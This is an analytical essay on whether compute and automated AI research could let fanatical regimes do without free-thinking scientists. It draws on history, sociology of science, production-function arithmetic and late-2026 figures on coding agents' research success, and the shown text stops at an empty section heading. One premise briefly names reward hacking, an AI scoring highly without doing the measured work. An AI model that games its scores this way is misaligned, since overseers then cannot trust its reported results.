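# Whether automated AI research would end fanatical regimes' dependence on free-thinking scientists

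## Why dogmatic regimes have depended on scientists who think for themselves

Modern governments rely on scientists for weapons, medicine, industry and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that enforce an official dogma rely on them too, but usually uneasily, because much of research consists of finding out that somebody was wrong. Such governments have driven scientists abroad, dismissed them for their ancestry or opinions, or kept them at work under suspicion, and have often lost knowledge as a result. Now that AI systems can do some of the work of research, a dogmatic government might hope to acquire enough computing power to have machines do the research, and so stop needing people who think for themselves. Whether this would work depends on what the government needed those people for.

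### Fanaticism, compute and automated research

The definition of fanaticism used below comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that David Althaus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which dates it to 12 February 2026. Althaus mentions Clare Harris as a co-author. They define ideological fanaticism as the combination of dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

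Each of the three components comes in degrees, and a person can have much of one and little of another. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" (a Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in), who lacks the certainty and might therefore change his mind. Certainty is the component that interferes with science. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan to the effect that their organisation could not make mistakes. An agronomist working under that slogan would have trouble attributing a failed rice crop to the organisation's decisions, even if they had caused it.

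A fanatical regime is a government run on such an ideology. This is a much smaller class than authoritarian regimes, many of which are pragmatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies only three present-day authoritarian states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea, and Afghanistan under the Taliban. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Althaus and his co-authors consider China authoritarian but far from truly fanatical. It systematically enforces ideological conformity, but they say technocrats long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with something more practical. They also say that they are not experts on these countries and that reasonable observers will disagree. If they are right about China, the obvious example of an unfree state that is good at AI, its success is evidence about pragmatic authoritarian regimes rather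 than fanatical ones.

A free-thinking scientist here means a researcher who follows the evidence and reports what it shows, even when it contradicts authority. Such a scientist need not have liberal politics. For example, a loyal party member who tells the minister that the reactor design will not work meets this definition.

Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI by coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. People often confuse this with AI that does other kinds of science, such as proposing a drug molecule or a new alloy for a missile.

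The claim that automation would end a regime's dependence on scientists rests mostly on AI that can improve AI. An experiment in AI research is mostly a program running on chips, so a machine that can write and launch programs could in principle carry out the whole research cycle alone, whereas an experiment in metallurgy needs a furnace and someone to tend it. A regime whose AI can only help with chemistry still needs researchers at home or a company abroad to build the next system. If the AI can build its own successor, the regime may no longer need AI researchers, and it can apply each better model to chemistry, codebreaking or propaganda.

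### The price of dogma and two ways of avoiding it

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses the term "epistemic penalty" for the scientific and strategic competence a regime loses by rejecting evidence. Its examples include the Great Leap Forward, in which Mao applied delusional theories of agriculture across China and around 30 million people died. Another is Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". A strategic example is ISIS, which spent scarce resources holding Dabiq, a town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle.

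Althaus and his co-authors expect the penalty to compound, so fanatics' prospects worsen the longer the world takes to reach very powerful AI. They also think the penalty may grow as the world gets more complicated. A regime that insists on an AI that agrees with it may lose to rivals whose AI is built to seek the truth. Althaus and his co-authors note that all this matters little if fanatics reach very powerful AI first, but they consider it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI.

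Such regimes also lose educated people to other countries. Nazi Germany drove out its Jewish scientists, many of whom later worked for the countries that defeated it. Russia has lost many educated people since 2022. Even China, after decades of growth, loses much of its scientific talent. Over 70% of Chinese students who take doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there, according to figures the essay takes from a 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

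Yet fanatical regimes have built advanced technology, such as Nazi Germany's V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Althaus and his co-authors attribute this to two strategies. The first is compartmentalisation, which means allowing evidence-based thinking in selected fields while enforcing dogma everywhere else. They say it helped the Soviet Union remain a superpower for decades despite a severely inefficient economy. The second is theft from more open societies. They worry that states with strong hacking units could now steal the trained parameters of leading AI models, which are the numbers that encode a model's abilities.

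This account can fit any outcome, because it attributes a fanatical regime's technological failures to the epistemic penalty and its successes to compartmentalisation or theft. The essay uses its cases as illustrations and does not count how often dogma made a project fail or how often the regime got round it. Althaus and his co-authors later observe that fanatical regimes can often maintain or even advance their technology while philosophy, moral reflection and public decision-making deteriorate, which they call "differential intellectual regress". This does not flatly contradict the epistemic penalty, since a regime can advance and still fall behind, but it makes the penalty narrower than the famine and the failed bomb suggest.

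Althaus makes a similar point in a reply to a critic under the essay, writing that scientific and technological progress requires "some narrow form of rationality", which a regime can keep while rejecting the wider commitment to reason and evidence. This seems right, and it makes what the regime needs much easier to automate, because a machine would have to supply only honest engineering, not a free society.

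### What the regime needs from its scientists

The dependence has three parts, and automated research might remove one without removing the others. The regime needs talented people. It needs conditions in which those people can contradict authority, at least about their own subject. It also has to accept that they can leave or refuse to cooperate.

The old remedies each solved only part of this problem. Compartmentalisation lets a small, protected group of scientists contradict official doctrine, but the regime still has to find gifted people for the group, and they may still want to leave. Theft gives the regime the work of foreigners who would never have worked for it, but someone at home has to understand what was stolen, and the regime usually remains behind the countries it steals from.

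*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses two events to study how much a country loses when it expels its scientists. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars in 1933, and some German and Austrian science departments lost many people while others lost none. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed the facilities of some departments and spared others. Simply comparing universities that have many good scientists with those that have few would not isolate the scientists' effect, because strong departments attract both good people and good laboratories. Comparing departments by what they lost separates the effect of people from the effect of buildings and equipment, provided that neither the dismissals nor the bombing followed how well a department was going to do anyway.

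Dismissing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely output varies). That was about four times the drop of 0.05 standard deviations when bombing destroyed 10% of its physical capital. Dismissing the stars did far more damage than dismissing the average scientist. The loss from bombing did not persist, but the loss from dismissals lasted well after the regime that caused it had gone. A plausible reason is that strong scientists attract and train other strong scientists, so a department that loses them also loses the people who would have come later.

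This is good evidence that people were hard to replace. It is evidence about less than one might think, for a few reasons.

- Every department in the comparison, hit or spared, worked under the same government during the Nazi years. Whatever dogma cost all of them drops out. The study measures the missing people and tells us almost nothing about the missing freedom, so the total damage to German science could have been considerably larger.
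- The government mostly dismissed people for being Jewish or for their politics, and not for what they had said about physics. Strictly, then, the result is that the regime needed scientists whom it hated. That it needed scientists who contradicted it is a separate claim.
- A tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings do not cost the same, so the factor of four is not a guide to how a government should spend its money.
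- The laboratories were those of the 1940s, and much research since then has come to lean on far more expensive equipment.

The case for automation starts from this point about equipment. AI research relies on equipment about as heavily as any intellectual work does, and that equipment is no longer only a tool for scientists. If chips can run a system that does a scientist's job, Waldinger's human and physical capital are no longer separate, and a regime could rebuild a lost department as German universities rebuilt their bombed laboratories. The historical result doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that no such substitute existed in the middle of the twentieth century.

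The classic account of why science needs room for disagreement is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1942 essay, now usually known as *The Normative Structure of Science*. Writing with Nazi Germany in mind, he described four norms to which scientists hold one another. Universalism means that a claim is judged by impersonal tests, whoever makes it. "Communism", by which Merton meant common ownership, means that findings belong to everybody and secrecy is a breach. Disinterestedness means that the scrutiny of colleagues keeps a researcher's private stake from deciding the result. Organised scepticism means withholding judgement until the evidence is in, and examining even beliefs that church or state holds sacred.

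A fanatical regime violates two of these norms. It violates universalism when it rejects relativity because Einstein was Jewish, and organised scepticism when it puts its doctrine beyond question. But the norms are probably not all equally necessary. Weapons laboratories in democracies get results even though they keep secrets, which violates the norm of sharing findings. Scepticism about the work at hand seems hardest to give up, because somebody has to be able to tell the director that a result is false without losing their job.

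Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who had left Berlin in 1933, made a different argument in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He thought a central authority that tried to direct science would bring it close to a standstill, because thousands of researchers, each of whom understands only a sliver of the whole, coordinate by responding to one another's work. He compared them to a group of people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each takes a share of the pieces away and works alone, they get almost nowhere, since few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If they all wait for a supervisor's instructions, the group is only as quick as the supervisor. They make progress when they work in sight of one another, so that each person can watch for the next step that somebody else's piece has just made possible.

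Polanyi thought scientists were subject to one another's authority. They judge each other quite severely, and because those in neighbouring fields can assess each other's work, their overlapping judgments create a common standard across science. Under that standard, scientists must conform a good deal, but they are also rewarded for overturning accepted results. This system is hard to reconcile with verdicts from outsiders who have not seen the work.

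Neither Merton nor Polanyi measured anything, and Soviet nuclear weapons count against a strong reading of either argument. A fairer reading is that a regime can plan a project whose goal is already clear, protect the people on it, and often succeed, but will do worse where nobody yet knows what the next step is. The two arguments also have different implications for automation. Merton's implies that the research process needs something that can report an unwelcome result and get a hearing. Polanyi's implies that it needs many partly independent judgements that respond to one another, though it is not obvious that these must be human or belong to different owners.

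Scientists who dislike a regime can emigrate, and may end up working for a rival. Wartime Germany and present-day North Korea prevented people from leaving, and Althaus and his co-authors expect that future fanatical regimes could do the same. But scientists who cannot leave can still work slowly, avoid sensitive subjects, or keep quiet about errors in a superior's plan. This last response connects the problem of exit to that of contradiction, because frightened people stop reporting problems long before they stop coming to work.

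China's experience suggests that a large country can lose many researchers to emigration and remain formidable, because it trains so many. A small country with few trained researchers cannot replace its losses as easily, and the three states that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classes as fanatical are poor compared with China. Automation would appeal most to those states, because copies of a model cannot emigrate.

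### Unfree states can innovate

One objection to this argument is that its premise is out of date, because authoritarian states have shown that they can do frontier technology well. The best evidence for this objection is a study of China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of government contracts for facial-recognition software and of what the contracted firms later produced. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI. Where they had bought more of it, later unrest was lower. The firms that won the contracts afterwards innovated more, for commercial customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export.

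So an autocracy's demand for political control spurred innovation in AI, and that innovation helped secure the autocracy. This refutes the crude view that unfree countries cannot innovate. It also fits the narrower view that such regimes depend on honest work on the technical problem, not on political liberty in general.

*AI-tocracy* shows much less about fanatical regimes. China is not one, if the classification above is right. Facial recognition is also an unusually easy case, because it contradicts no doctrine, so engineers can make it more accurate without telling the party that it is wrong about anything. The official who buys it wants it to be accurate, and can check fairly directly whether it picks out the right person. The firms could also draw on published research from around the world, much of it by scientists in open societies. The paper leaves open what happens when a regime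 needs a finding that its ideology forbids, or when there is little new foreign research to use, and a fanatical regime would be working under those conditions.

The objection still weakens the argument somewhat. If a regime can get good AI work from people who are left alone only on technical questions, then it only ever partly depended on free thinkers, and automation has less to replace.

### The argument from automation

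No published work seems to state the whole argument that automation could free these regimes from depending on free-thinking scientists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* explains the dependence, but its discussion of AI is mostly about fanatics stealing or seizing powerful systems and what they would do next. The argument that AI could replace the scientists goes a step further. The version below is a reconstruction that tries to make every assumption explicit.

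1. **Compute can stand in for researchers.** Economists would put this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as researchers. The simplest case would be compute-heavy scaling, in which developers improve AI mainly by using more compute and data and not by having new ideas.
2. **AI systems can do AI research.** They can do it now or will soon, across the whole cycle from idea to analysis, without a strong human researcher stepping in at the difficult points.
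3. **A closed regime can get the models and the chips.** It might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), steal a better one, and buy or smuggle the hardware.
4. **The regime can do without tacit knowledge, or get it some other way.** Tacit knowledge is skill that people have and pass on by working together but have not fully written down, such as a sense of why a large training run is going wrong.
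5. **The regime can tell whether the research has worked.** This is harder than it sounds, because of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.
6. **Doctrine does not spoil the reasoning.** Either one AI can recite the official line in public and think straight in the laboratory, a possibility that Althaus and his co-authors raise in passing, or the regime can keep separate systems for the two jobs.
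7. **Someone or something can choose what to research.** Researchers call this skill research taste: judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.
8. **The people who remain have no hold over the regime.** There are few enough of them, or they are loyal or replaceable enough, that their leaving or refusing no longer matters.

If all eight hold, a fanatical regime no longer depends on free-thinking scientists.

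If each of the argument's eight premises had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the probability that all eight were true would be about 43%. That figure is only an illustration, and the premises are certainly not independent, because a system good enough to do all of AI research would probably also have absorbed much tacit knowledge and some research taste. Long lists of conditions tend to make any conclusion look less likely than it is, which is a reason to be a little wary of this one.

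Even if AI cannot fully automate research, a regime would not necessarily depend on scientists as much as before. If machines did nearly all the work but could not be trusted to grade it, the regime would need a few dozen people who can judge results and are willing to report bad ones, instead of thousands of researchers. It would depend on far fewer people, but in some respects more heavily on each, since losing any one of them would do more damage.

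How strong the premises have to be depends on what the regime wants. To overtake the leading AI companies, it would need every premise to hold in a demanding form, including access to far more compute than any fanatical state can afford today. To run competent surveillance, improve its missiles and keep its population quiet, it could make do with a handful of supervised experts, imperfect judgement about what to study, and models some way behind the best. These more modest goals are probably closer to what Iran or North Korea would settle for.

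## How far computing power can replace researchers

The argument's first premise is that computing power can substitute for researchers. The best-known source for this is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but other researchers later got better results with more general methods that used far more computing power.

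If AI advances by scaling up known methods, a regime can buy a substitute for the free-thinking scientists its ideology drives away. It would need chips, electricity, data and staff able to apply those methods at a larger scale, and the staff would seldom have to question anything.

The essay doesn't go this far. Sutton was advising researchers on which methods to work on, and people still had to invent the methods that won, large-scale search and learning, before more compute could do much good.

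### How far better methods depend on scale

AI also improves through better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This counts against the scaling argument, because a regime that bought chips but still used 2012 algorithms would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute to reach the same performance in 2023.

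In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency came from. They took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, which left nearly all of the gain unexplained.

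Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so the 88% depends heavily on the extrapolation.

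If the extrapolation is about right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was a couple of ideas that produced larger gains as compute grew. This helps the scaling argument because both ideas were published, so a regime could use them without ever having employed the people who had them. But it also hurts the argument, because the gains come only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has favoured developers with a lot of compute over smaller ones.

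*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives another possible explanation for this result in an appendix. Developers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they planned to train at that scale and looked only for such ideas. In that case, a regime with few chips might find other ideas that suit small models, though nobody knows whether there are enough of them.

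A regime that relies on computing power instead of its own researchers still needs researchers elsewhere to keep publishing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with less compute catch up with the leaders, and makes the simplifying assumption that all developers share better algorithms. The paper acknowledges that leading companies can keep their innovations secret, which could slow catching up substantially, though in the long run it would continue as long as some progress was still shared.

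### A worked example

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A simple one for research is:

R = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of research a country gets done in a given period, C is the compute it has for experiments, and L is its research labour. The two halves give compute and labour equal weight. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and is easier to interpret when converted into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and when it is large, they are nearly interchangeable. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(CL).

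A rival with C = 1 and L = 1 produces R = 1 whatever σ is. A fanatical regime has the same compute but has driven away nine in ten of its researchers, so its L is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the regime's output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 10), or 0.18. Its output is 0.32 if σ is 1 and 0.43 if σ is 2. Compute offsets part of the loss, but even when it substitutes fairly easily for researchers, the regime does less than half as much research as its rival.

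Now suppose that each side uses a fifth of its compute to run AI researchers, and that this gives the rival ten times as much labour as its human staff supply. The rival then has 11 units of labour and the regime 10.1, so the loss of the scientists whom the regime expelled hardly matters any more.

| The regime's output as a share of the rival's | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, a tenth of the researchers, no AI labour | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
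| The same, after both sides buy AI labour | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| A tenth of the compute and a tenth of the researchers, no AI labour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same, after both sides buy AI labour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As the bottom half of the table shows, a poor regime with a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so it stays exactly as far behind as it was. At every value of the elasticity σ, automation closes the gap caused by a lack of scientists but not the gap caused by a lack of chips. The regime's relative position therefore depends much more on how much compute it has than on the elasticity.

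σ does matter for how much AI labour can achieve without more chips for experiments. At σ = 0.5 and C = 1, a country with unlimited AI labour gets an R of at most 2, because the labour term in the formula shrinks to zero, leaving 1 ÷ ½. A regime with a tenth of the compute can reach at most 0.2, which is a fifth of what its rival managed with human scientists alone. If σ is 1 or higher, adding AI labour can raise R without limit.

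The example rests on several assumptions, some of which flatter the regime.

The example assumes that both sides have equally good models. If a unit of compute yields half as much AI labour for the regime as for its rival, a regime with equal compute reaches 0.93 of the rival's output at σ = 0.5, 0.68 at σ = 1 and 0.56 at σ = 2. The loss is larger at higher σ because labour can do more. The example also assumes that both sides start with the same software. R is the effort a country puts in, and a regime that puts in equal effort but starts with older software may just rediscover what its rival already knows.

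The more doubtful assumption is that AI labour can do everything human researchers do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and start from the observation that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which only humans can do until the models improve. If AI can do half of the research tasks, the remaining people concentrate on the other half, and the elasticity between the halves is also 0.5, the regime with equal compute reaches about 40% of its rival's output instead of 99%, because it drove away scientists who could have done the other half.

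The calculation also assumes constant returns, so that ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the output. In practice large research efforts probably duplicate some work, in which case an effort with a tenth of the inputs would produce more than a tenth of the output. The equal weights are also arbitrary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses σ = 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development in general. With that weight, the regime that has lost nine-tenths of its researchers starts at 0.20 of its rival's output rather than 0.32. But the general figure is a poor guide to AI research, which spends a far larger share of its money on chips.

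### Estimates of the elasticity

The obvious way to measure σ would be to give research teams random amounts of compute and staff and measure their output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies do this, but admit it would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from prices instead. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't will hardly change its mix. The size of that response is an estimate of σ.

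The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With compute measured in the ordinary way, σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, which means they can easily replace each other.

A second version of the analysis used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of the amount of compute. Experiments near the frontier take more compute as leading models grow, so researchers may need a certain number of these experiments rather than a certain amount of compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

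The two results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Relative to wages, compute became much cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. In the ordinary version, they were spending more on something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute was replacing researchers. In the frontier version, the experiments were getting more expensive, so the same shift suggests that companies needed them and could not easily use more researchers instead.

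Neither figure is very reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The definitions may differ, and using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but that is hard to check when the estimates disagree so widely.

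The assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero. That regression controls for training compute, and research compute is by construction a fixed fraction of training compute. Largely the same quantity therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which explains the nearly perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong, since a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

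The estimate of 2.58 is not robust either. It fell to 1.49 when the paper used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when it calculated the price of compute differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But in its model, a value below 1 means that research runs into a ceiling, however much AI labour is added, while a value above 1 means that more AI labour can keep speeding it up.

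Both estimates may be partly right. AI researchers can substitute labour for compute by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on small models. Eventually, though, somebody has to check whether the idea works at full size, and cleverness does not much reduce the compute that test needs. If so, σ falls as labour becomes abundant, and the regime would gain more from adding AI researchers early on than later.

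More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) mentions that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves the issue to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop at which experts disagreed about whether automated AI research would speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will resolve the disagreement, because it rested on different assumptions about how AI research works.

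Reports from inside OpenAI loosely fit the view that AI research needs both researchers and compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) relays the company's statement that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI linked the record both to more use of its coding agents and to more available compute, and it expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites people close to the company who said that researchers not working on language models often had requests for compute refused, or got too little to validate their work. This may only reflect the company's priorities, and its chief research officer rejected the claim that it was neglecting long-term research, but talented researchers evidently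 couldn't finish their work without enough compute.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI compared the inputs more directly for *Research acceleration* (2026), an update it published in November. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the number of respondents at 101.

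The survey doesn't measure σ, because σ describes how the trade-off changes when one input becomes scarce, and the survey gives only one point on the curve. If giving up 30% of compute and giving up 40% of colleagues are each worth the same agents, then either loss should hurt a team about equally. The production function above can reproduce that result at any elasticity with a small change to the weight on compute, which is 0.61 if σ is 0.5, 0.59 if σ is 1, and 0.58 if σ is 2. The answers suggest that these researchers value a given percentage of compute somewhat more than the same percentage of colleagues, but they don't show whether one could replace the other.

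The survey also has the usual problems of hypothetical questions, since nobody had to give anything up. Three months is too short for a team to reorganise, and the respondents work at one of the best-equipped companies in the world. A regime that has lost 90% of its researchers is in a very different position from a team that imagines losing 40%. The survey does support the view that agents already do a large amount of work that people would otherwise have to do, at least in the opinion of those who use them.

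Cunningham and colleagues propose a better survey, in which companies would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. This varies the inputs separately, but the answers would have to be very precise. In the worked example, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times the researchers, output would rise to 1.8 times its old level in the first case and 4.3 times in the second, a much clearer difference, but no manager has seen such a team.

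### Whether automated research can feed on itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the regime's AI researchers are a fixed workforce. A more ambitious hope is that these researchers improve the models, the better models do more research, and a modest stock of chips is enough to keep the process going. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress in AI capabilities speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

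Their test for it is a product of three quantities, which has to be greater than 1.

1. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. They set it at 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year.
2. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability.
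3. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds around seven points to the index.

There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, but it is possible to calculate how large the response would have to be for the next tripling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. That tripling would need about three times the research effort. Effort would therefore have to rise by about 15% for each point of capability, since seven points at 15% each compound to nearly three times the effort.

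For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham's team thinks the engineers very likely overestimated, which would make the true figure even lower. They conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

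The paper describes this calculation as rough. One of the estimates it lists, which counts every stage of development, has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then pass it. But research effort has probably grown faster than the paper assumes, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort raises the threshold again.

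As long as the loop stays below the threshold, a regime running AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips cannot expect progress to keep its pace, and would have to keep adding compute or people. If the loop crosses the threshold, the developers with the best models and the most chips are likely to reach it first, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then turn into large differences in power.

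The leading companies also benefit from a financial feedback loop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes in its fuller model. Better AI models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models better. A regime under sanctions, with few foreign customers, would mostly have to pay for its chips out of its own budget.

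## How much AI research machines do by late 2026

Chips can replace scientists only if the AI running on them can do scientists' work. By late 2026, AI systems do a large part of the daily work of AI research at the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures that give a rough idea of how large.

The figures could mean that AI makes existing researchers faster, or that a laboratory could now manage without most or even all of its researchers. If AI only makes researchers faster, it does little for a fanatical regime that has hardly any left.

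### What agents do at each stage

In September 2026 OpenAI reported how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks on their own by writing and running programs. The company sorted the work into six stages, following a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents did more at every stage in August than in January. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August researchers also used them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

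In its November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete different kinds of work without a person's help.

| Stage | Work | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building | Environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Building | Code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |
| Running | Launching training runs | 35% |
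| Running | Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Analysing | Analytical tasks in general | 58% |
| Communicating | Communication tasks in general | 69% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the rates for infrastructure, analysis and communication. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the rate for environments, as well as 72% for answering technical questions.

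The evidence on how much deciding and designing machines do comes mostly from the researchers' own reports. OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and its researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models.

Monitoring a training run probably suits an agent because it involves watching the same measurements for a long time, and many of the problems that arise have occurred before. Launching a run leaves less room for error, since the code, data and settings all have to be right at once.

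The rates for building can be low even though these systems are best known for programming, because an agent can write most of a program without finishing it alone. If an agent writes 95% of the code and a researcher has to fix the other 5%, the agent has still failed the task. Anthropic said in August that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software (Benzinga, 2026), but the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether the researcher could leave.

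Agents have replaced some human help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

### Longer tasks

On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

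OpenAI cautions that part of this rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could raise the average a lot even if agents never improved. Suppose agents always managed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If researchers at first delegated only the coding, and later delegated two monitoring tasks for every three coding tasks, the average would rise from 25% to 47%.

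The bias could also run the other way. OpenAI said in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work, which would hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, because a three-hour task can be easy or hard.

According to the September report, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

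The writer Ramez Naam sets a stricter standard in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Using the companies' own data, he puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

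Whether 80% is the right standard depends on who is checking the work. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can start. An agent with a 46% chance of succeeding at each task would complete about one such project in 2,400. If somebody reliably spots each failure and lets the agent try each task up to five times, the chance of finishing rises to about 62%. That figure is too high because it assumes the attempts are independent, when an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Even so, a laboratory with someone who can recognise failed results would get far more out of an unreliable agent than a laboratory without such a person.

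### How much faster the research goes

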